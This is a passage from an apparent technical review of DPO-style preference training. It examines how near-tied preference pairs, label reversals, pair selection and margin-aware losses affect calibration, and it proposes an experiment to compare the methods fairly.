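The method is the same as DPO at w = 1, ignores the label at w = 1/2, and treats it as reversed at w = 0. Training alternates between updating the language model and estimating the reliabilities. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. In the language-model experiments, the contradiction initially had to exceed 0.85 times a robust estimate of the margins' standard deviation.

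The method down-weights labels that have low probability under the model, rather than close pairs. A pair with a margin close to zero therefore keeps its full weight, and so does a near tie on which the model is already overconfident in the label's direction. When w is between 1/2 and 1, a single hard label still has no finite best margin.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any such method can detect reversed labels. If a label is equally likely to be faithful or reversed, even someone who knew the true margin d would misjudge which it was with probability at least 1 / (1 + e^|d|). This bound is 5% for a 95–5 pair and 45% for a 55–45 pair, which is barely better than guessing.

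They first tested the method in simulations where the true preferences were known and 10 to 40% of labels were reversed at random. The relative error in the estimated parameters averaged 0.38, compared with 0.63 for DPO. The estimated direction hardly improved, with an average angle of 0.378 compared with 0.383, so most of the gain came from estimating the size of the margins more accurately. DPO was underconfident about the true preferences here, because random reversals pull its margins towards zero.

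The language-model test used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. A reward model compared each result with that of DPO trained on the unaltered labels.

| Labels reversed | DPO | Conservative DPO | Reliability-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | not reported | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 55.1% |

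The reliability weights flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels and 11 to 13% of the others. Surprisingly, this partial correction fully offset the damage, and the method also gained slightly when no labels were reversed. Some of its benefit probably comes from something other than undoing the reversals, such as weakening the updates from pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Conservative DPO was given the true reversal rate and still did worse than DPO, so allowing for label errors does not by itself raise the win rate.

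The experiment reversed the preference in clear and close pairs equally often, but natural mistakes are concentrated among near ties, where they are hardest to detect. Luo and colleagues leave ties for future work.

### Training on the widest gaps

Some developers, including the Llama 3 and Qwen2 teams, have left out close pairs before training. Several experiments support selecting pairs with wide gaps.

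In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested pair selection for image generation. They generated four images for each prompt, scored them with a reward model and trained with DPO on all six pairs, only the pair with the largest score gap, or only the pair with the smallest. Training on the largest gaps gave the fastest progress and the best final score, training on the smallest gaps gave the slowest progress, and training on all pairs fell in between. But choosing pairs by gap also changes which images the model learns to produce, because the winner in the widest pair is always the best of the four, while the winner in the closest pair may be only the second or third best.

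The same work proposes a loss that needs no pairs. It subtracts the group's mean from each image's score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get a coefficient, then trains the model towards images with positive coefficients and away from those with negative ones. Scores of 0.90, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 give coefficients of 1.7, −0.5, −0.6 and −0.6, so the three poor images count as almost equally poor. But scores of 0.10, 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07 give coefficients of 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3, because dividing by the standard deviation turns near-identical scores into a strong preference.

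Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, ran a similar test on text. They divided UltraFeedback pairs into three groups by the gap between the judge's scores, drew 5,000 pairs from each group and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each sample with DPO. Results on AlpacaEval 2 got worse as the gap shrank. The models trained on close pairs also learned more slowly and ended with smaller margins, so they may have done worse partly because training had changed them less.

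In a separate test, the researchers trained models on 2,000 pairs of responses with identical scores. Llama 3's length-controlled win rate fell from 3.7% to 2.7% when both responses were good and to 2.9% when both were poor. A Mistral model's rate rose from 2.4% to 4.2% with good pairs and to 3.3% with poor ones. A model seems to learn little from a modest number of exact ties, but they also do little harm.

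### Imitating the winner instead

Pang and colleagues argue that close pairs are still useful if the model simply imitates the winner. Their method, MixDPO, trains on pairs in order from the widest gap to the narrowest. It uses DPO until the gap falls below 0.5, then switches to supervised fine-tuning on the winners of the remaining 7,387 pairs. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, including those for Selective DPO, which discards difficult pairs.

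| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |

MixDPO scored highest on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench but below DPO on Arena-Hard. In an ablation with the same first stage, fine-tuning on the close pairs gave a higher length-controlled win rate than dropping them or continuing with DPO. But the result depends heavily on where the switch happens. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowered the length-controlled win rate to 6.5%, and raising it to 1.5 lowered it to 3.8%, both below DPO. Swapping the closest tenth of pairs with the next closest tenth reduced the win rate from 14.4% to 8.7%. The effect may therefore depend on the dataset and training settings as much as on near ties in general.

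Imitating the winner raises its likelihood, which protects it from displacement, but doesn't calibrate the margin. In the earlier notation, where u and v are the gradients of the winner's and loser's log-likelihoods, a small fine-tuning step changes the margin in proportion to |u|² − u·v, which doesn't depend on the quality gap. When u·v is small compared with |u|², the margin of a near tie keeps growing, and nothing in the fine-tuning loss stops it at the right value.

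### Selecting by the model's own difficulty

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) introduced Selective DPO, which measures difficulty by the DPO loss on held-out pairs and trains on a selected half of the data. In the paper's own tests, Selective DPO outperformed every baseline on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. But in Pang and colleagues' Llama 3 results above, it had an advantage only in the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate. With the instruction-tuned model, its length-controlled win rate was 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for DPO.

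The original study also reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. This brought only marginal gains, which the study treats as evidence that hard pairs are not necessarily mislabelled. Near ties would produce the same result, because reversing a nearly random label changes little on average. Larger models benefited more from hard pairs, so the study recommends matching the data to the model's capacity, which may mean keeping pairs for a large model that would be dropped for a small one.

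A third approach, *RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026), removes some pairs and widens the margins of others. It trains a first model on all the data and discards pairs that the base model ranks wrongly and the trained model ranks even more wrongly. It then keeps fewer of the pairs whose margins are still small, and adds a loss term that increases margins that are below the median. The published formula for the second step does the reverse of what the text describes, keeping small-margin pairs more often than large-margin ones. The added loss term widens the margin of any near tie that survives the filter. *RMO* reports average gains of 3.4% in length-controlled win rate and 5.2% in raw win rate, which are good benchmark results but give no reason to expect better calibration.

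### Why the results conflict

The methods mean different things by a close or difficult pair.

| Method | What marks a pair | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | Its batch has a small average implicit margin | Lower β |
| Margin-Adaptive DPO | Small difference in a reward model's scores | Exaggerated target |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | The model clearly contradicts the label | Less weight, or a reversed label |
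| MixDPO | Judge's scores differ by less than 0.5 | Imitation of the winner |
| Selective DPO | High DPO loss on held-out pairs | Removal |
| RMO | Small difference in the two log-likelihoods | Less frequent use, then a push apart |

These measures can disagree about the same pair. A near tie with a margin of zero has a DPO loss of 0.69, while a clear pair that the model ranks backwards has a much higher loss, so Selective DPO is more likely to remove the clear pair. Pang and colleagues found that the judge's score gap rises with a reward model's gap but is negatively correlated with the distance between the responses' embeddings. Kim and colleagues had found the opposite tendency for similarity in the same dataset. A method that detects near ties by similarity could therefore select very different pairs depending on how it measures similarity.

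Both sides are also right about how informative near ties are, because calibration depends on the size of a pair's margin, while filtering for a better chat model depends mostly on its direction. The Fisher information that one label provides about the size of the margin is p · (1 − p). This is 0.25 for a 55–45 pair and 0.05 for a 95–5 pair, so the near tie is about five times as informative. But if there is no prior reason to favor either response, a label provides only 0.007 bits about which is better for the 55–45 pair, compared with 0.71 bits for the 95–5 pair, about a hundred times as much.

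It also matters why a pair is close. A model can learn little from two answers that differ only by a synonym, whatever weight the pair gets. But if one answer is more complete and the other is easier to read, a near tie shows how people trade completeness against readability, and a model trained only on the best and worst answers may never learn that trade-off.

Comparing a model trained on 5,000 close pairs with one trained on 5,000 clear pairs shows which kind is more useful to a developer who can collect only 5,000, but not whether a developer who already has both should drop the close ones. Using the same learning rate, β and number of steps for both sets favors the clear pairs, because consistent labels move the model further from the reference model in the same number of steps. A fairer test would compare the two models at equal divergence from the reference.

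The datasets also differ in label noise. Rho's labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so a reward model trained on thousands of them can recover small preferences that no single label reveals. In UltraFeedback, a half-point gap may reflect only the judge's inconsistency, and exaggerating it would then amplify an error. Rho's strongest evidence for amplifying small gaps and the strongest evidence for dropping near-tied pairs therefore come from datasets in which a small gap means different things.

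## How to test whether a margin-aware loss is calibrated

Because overconfidence on near-tied pairs can cancel out underconfidence on clear ones, a fair test has to group pairs by quality gap and compare confidence with accuracy within each group. The calibration result for MMPO pools all pairs, so it can't rule out such cancellation. Chen and colleagues separated tied translation pairs from clear ones, but they had no human choices to compare the predictions with.

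Splitting the data into groups makes chance errors larger. In a group of 100 pairs with a true preference rate of 55%, the observed rate has a standard error of 5 points, so a perfectly calibrated model's prediction would differ from it by about 4 points on average. ECE adds up absolute errors, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. About 2,400 pairs per group are enough to measure the rate to within 2 points with 95% confidence.

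Grouping pairs by how much people disagree requires separate labels from those used to test the model. Suppose ten people judge each pair and the researcher counts every 5–5 split as a near tie. About 10% of the pairs on which people in general divide 70–30 will be counted as near ties by chance. If the researcher then tests the model against the same ten labels, 50% looks like the right prediction for these pairs, although the true figure is 70%. Grouping by five of the judgements and testing against the other five avoids this.

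### Scoring each pair in both orders

A test that uses σ(d) only for the labelled winner counts every outcome as a win. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, scores each pair twice, once in the original order and once with the responses swapped and the label reversed. If the model gives the winner 86%, the test records an 86% prediction with a win and a 14% prediction with a loss. With an even number of equal bins, this gives the same ECE as comparing the model's confidence in its preferred response with the model's accuracy.

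An odd number of equal bins hides errors on near ties. With five bins, the middle one runs from 40% to 60%. Each pair in it contributes two predictions, one for each response, that average 50%. It also contributes one win and one loss, so the bin shows no error regardless of which response people prefer.

ECE also has a loophole. A model that predicts exactly 50% for every pair has an ECE of zero in every gap group, though it has learned nothing. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), closes the loophole. If people prefer a response with frequency p and the model predicts q, the expected score is

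p · (1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the same for every model, so the difference between two models' Brier scores on the same pairs estimates the difference in their squared errors, even though nobody knows p for any single pair. On a 55–45 pair, predicting 80% instead of 55% raises the expected Brier score by 0.0625, while predicting 50% raises it by only 0.0025.

One method in *RewardUQ* averages a DPO model's implicit rewards over several runs, each with random parts of the last hidden layer switched off. The researchers trained the model on about 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs and tested it on RewardBench. Its ECE was below 0.1 with both 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, as was every other method's. However, they had chosen the training settings partly by requiring an ECE of at most 0.05 on validation data. The result therefore shows that DPO's implicit rewards can be fairly well calibrated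 overall if a developer selects for calibration, but not that they usually are. The smaller models mostly predicted values near 50% and were slightly overconfident when they predicted anything else.

### Rescaling as the rival to beat

The easiest way to calibrate a DPO model is to leave its training unchanged and divide all its margins by one constant, T. To apply this method, called temperature scaling, the developer collects human choices on held-out pairs and picks the T that minimises the average of −log σ(d/T), where d is the margin of the response that people chose. With 500 pairs whose correct margins are around 1.8, the standard error of T is only about 7%.

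Because d is β times a log-likelihood ratio, dividing d by T is equivalent to computing it from the same model with a smaller β. This doesn't change the text the model writes. A new loss is worth using for calibration only if it calibrates better than this rescaling.

The table shows two hypothetical DPO models, tested on equal numbers of 55–45 and 95–5 pairs. Model A's margins are three times too large for both kinds of pair. Model B has a margin of 2 on the 55–45 pairs and 4 on the 95–5 pairs.

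| Model | True preference | Prediction before rescaling | Prediction with the best T |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (T = 3) | 55% | 65% | 55% |
| A (T = 3) | 95% | over 99.9% | 95% |
| B (T = 2.1) | 55% | 88% | 72% |
| B (T = 2.1) | 95% | 98% | 87% |

Rescaling repairs model A completely. For model B, the best constant leaves the near ties 17 points too high and makes the clear pairs 8 points too low. Rescaling also can't change the order of the margins, so a near tie with a larger margin than a clear pair keeps the larger margin.

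In the translation experiment, DPO-RK and DPO-D increased the margins on clear pairs relative to the spread on tied pairs, which suggests that tie labels can increase this ratio in a way that rescaling can't.

If the judge's scores are available at test time, a developer can also predict preferences without the trained model, using σ(γ · g), where g is the quality gap and γ is fitted to people's choices. If a model trained with a margin-aware loss predicts no better than this formula, it has learned nothing about preferences beyond what the scores already contain.

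A constant fitted on one kind of pair may be wrong for another. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts. The training data covered 47 pairings of summary-writing systems, while the validation data covered 241. Their explicit reward models were more accurate when the score difference was larger, but the accuracy didn't match the probability that the sigmoid assigns to each difference. They suspect the variety of the validation data is one reason. A calibration test should therefore use responses from the systems whose outputs the model will later compare.

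### Errors in the quality gap

Margin-aware losses depend on a measured gap, and every way of measuring it introduces errors. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) points out that annotators who agree on which response is better may still give inconsistent scores. One annotator might score two responses 9 and 6, a gap of 3, while another scores them 8 and 7, a gap of 1. With γ = 0.33, MMPO would set a target of 73% for the first annotator and 58% for the second.

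A rating scale can also be misread. In the Reddit data, annotators rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 9. Huang and colleagues report how often their reward models chose the same summary as the annotator at each confidence level. The figures below are for the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters.

| Recorded confidence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
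| Accuracy | 79.5% | 71.8% | 67.4% | 58.9% | 58.1% | 65.5% | 70.4% | 76.5% |

The researchers were surprised that accuracy was so high at very low confidence. This would make sense if the scale runs from certainty about one summary to certainty about the other, with the close calls in the middle. In that case, a developer who used the raw rating as the preference margin would treat some of the clearest pairs as near ties. The rating's distance from the middle is more informative, since accuracy rises with it from about 58% to almost 80%.

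Judge models and reward models are more consistent than a crowd of annotators, but they disagree with one another. Chittepu and colleagues compared UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4.1-mini on responses to 512 prompts. The two preferred the same response 69% of the time. If they err independently and equally often, each is wrong about 19% of the time.

Some methods take the gap from a DPO model's own margins. That may be a poor choice, because Huang and colleagues found DPO's implicit rewards less accurate on validation data than explicit reward models at each of the three model sizes they trained. Text similarity can also mislead, because a right answer and a wrong one may look nearly identical.

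Even unbiased noise makes tied responses look different. Suppose a judge scores two equally good responses, each with an error whose standard deviation is 1 point. Whichever response scores higher becomes the winner, so the recorded gap is never negative and averages 1.1 points. MMPO with γ = 0.33 would give such pairs an average target of about 59%. If the model can fit each pair separately, it ends up 9 points overconfident, which is still much better than under DPO, whose target is 100%.

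The log offset is more sensitive to this noise. A gap of 1.1 gives the pair an initial weight of 0.53, slightly above DPO's 0.5, although with a perfect judge its weight would be zero. Filters that drop pairs below a threshold have a different problem, since noise moves some near ties above the threshold and some clear pairs below it.

The test can detect these errors only if its labels come from a different source than the gaps. If the same judge supplies both, a model can pass by reproducing the judge's mistakes.

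### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu and colleagues propose replacing scores with comparisons. Annotators see two preference pairs, which may have different prompts, and say which pair shows the stronger preference. Earlier research suggests that people make comparative judgements more consistently than they give ratings.

The resulting method, DPO-PoP (for "preference over preference"), uses the weaker pair's margin as an offset for the stronger pair:

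−log σ(d_strong − m), where m is d_weak limited to the range from 0 to a chosen maximum.

The loss treats m as a constant, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The method calculates m with a slowly updated average of the model's parameters to keep m from changing abruptly.

The model trains only on the stronger pair in each comparison, so the choice of comparisons determines how much near ties affect training. With random sampling, a pair whose preference is stronger than 10% of the others is trained on in about 10% of its comparisons, and the weakest pairs are hardly trained on. Iterative sampling instead compares every pair with two weaker ones, so weak preferences get as much training as strong ones.

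Neither version is designed to calibrate margins. As with other offsets, a near-tied pair that is used in training still has no finite best margin. The comparisons also don't determine the scale of the margins, because doubling every margin would still satisfy every comparison. A developer would still need data on human choices to convert the margins into probabilities, for instance by fitting T.

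For the main experiments, the researchers derived the comparisons from UltraFeedback's scores and trained Llama 3.2 3B with six random seeds. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs, the Pearson correlation between the model's margins and the score gaps, the win rate against DPO as judged by UltraRM, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | Accuracy | Correlation with gap | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval 2 |
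|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | – | 11.7% |
| Offset of 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 0.29 | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Offset equal to the gap | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Weight equal to the gap | 72.1% | 0.34 | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% | 14.2% |

Iterative sampling raised accuracy by almost 9 points over DPO, mainly by getting more weak preferences right, while accuracy on strong preferences fell. Random sampling left accuracy unchanged but produced better text. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that iterative sampling overfits noisy weak preferences, but memorising noise in the training labels wouldn't raise accuracy on held-out pairs. The model must have learned something that predicts small score differences, perhaps a bias in the judge's scores that has little to do with quality.

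The correlations are low for every loss. Even at 0.36, the judge's gap accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the margins. Rescaling the margins doesn't change these correlations, so even a high correlation wouldn't prove that a model is calibrated. Margins ten times too large would have the same correlation as correct ones.

In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini made the comparisons of preference strength for 5,000 pairs. The test excluded comparisons in which GPT-4.1-mini found the two preferences equally strong. Random DPO-PoP beat DPO in 62.2% of head-to-head comparisons, while an offset equal to the gap won 56.9%. Accuracy was 63.0%, against 62.8% for DPO. It is not yet known whether human annotators would give equally useful labels.

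### Confidence in answers is a different quantity

Studies of overconfidence after DPO often measure the model's confidence that its own answer is correct, rather than σ(d), its predicted probability that people prefer one answer to another. A model can have high confidence that two summaries are both accurate and still give a σ(d) near 0.5 for the pair. It can also have low confidence that an answer is correct but assign a high probability to people preferring that answer to an insult.

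Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, measured this kind of confidence on seven benchmarks. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability of the chosen option relative to the others. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with DPO, with reinforcement learning, and with supervised fine-tuning. AUROC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

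| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that DPO makes models overconfident, but their results are mixed. AUROC fell, so confidence became a slightly worse guide to which answers were correct. Nearly all of the fall came from the GSM8K word problems, where AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. ECE improved, which they attribute to higher accuracy, since that by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. But this doesn't explain the result on TriviaQA questions without supporting documents, where accuracy fell by about 1 point and ECE still improved from 0.255 to 0.172. The starting model had also been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show what DPO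 does to a model that has only had supervised fine-tuning.

Models can also state their confidence in words. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their answers from 0 to 10. Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, gave a range of scores before DPO and mostly high ones afterwards. To find out why, the researchers attached high and low confidence scores to identical responses. Reward models tended to prefer the copy with the high score, even when the response was bad. The DPO-trained Tulu model, judged by its implicit reward, did the same.

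Leng and colleagues' remedy trains a reward model to favor high stated confidence in winning answers and low stated confidence in losing ones. In reinforcement learning with Llama 3 8B, it lowered ECE on GSM8K by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. A version for DPO also lowered ECE without reducing accuracy. For the calibration data, they kept only pairs with a large difference in scores. This makes sense for their purpose, because on a near tie the method would train a model to state low confidence in a losing answer that may be just as correct as the winner. However, their results therefore don't cover near-tied pairs.

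The more recent *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) modifies DPO itself. It breaks each response into a graph of claims and gives less weight to pairs whose graphs look unreliable. It reports an ECE of 0.087, against 0.101 for DPO, and a Brier score of 0.189, against 0.198. Calibration improved most for predictions above 90%. But the paper calculates both measures from a verifier's probabilities for individual claims and from a judge's confidence, not from the implicit margin. TUR-DPO also adds a separate reward difference to the implicit margin inside the loss, so σ(d) on its own wouldn't match people's preferences even if training worked perfectly.

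### An experiment that would decide the matter

An experiment could start with 2,000 held-out pairs, spread evenly over five ranges of the judge's quality gap, with many pairs having almost no gap. Ten people would judge each pair, half of them seeing the responses in reverse order. Five judgements per pair would be used for testing, giving 2,000 test judgements per range and a standard error of 1 to 1.5 percentage points. Researchers could use the other five to regroup the pairs by how much people disagree.

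All models would start from the same checkpoint and train on the same pairs, with several random seeds. The test would compare ordinary DPO, soft targets with γ fitted to human choices, a log offset, and a tie loss. For the offset and tie losses, the researchers would convert margins to probabilities with each loss's own formula, since the plain sigmoid would put these losses at an unfair disadvantage. Training length strongly affects DPO's margins, so they would test each model after one pass through the data and again after three.

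The researchers would then fit a constant T for each model, including DPO, on a separate set of human choices. Without this step, the comparison would mostly show which loss happened to produce margins on the right scale. They would report confidence minus accuracy for each range of the gap, along with the Brier score. They would measure text quality separately, at equal KL divergence from the reference model, so that a loss couldn't score better just by moving the model further from the reference.

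If rescaled DPO matched the other losses on both near ties and clear pairs, calibration would not require the quality gap, though using the gap might still improve the generated text. A margin-aware loss would be worth using for calibration if its Brier score were lower than rescaled DPO's on near ties and no higher on clear pairs. If that advantage appeared when the researchers grouped pairs by the judge's quality gap but disappeared when they grouped them by human disagreement, the model would have learned which pairs the judge scores closely rather than which pairs people disagree on.
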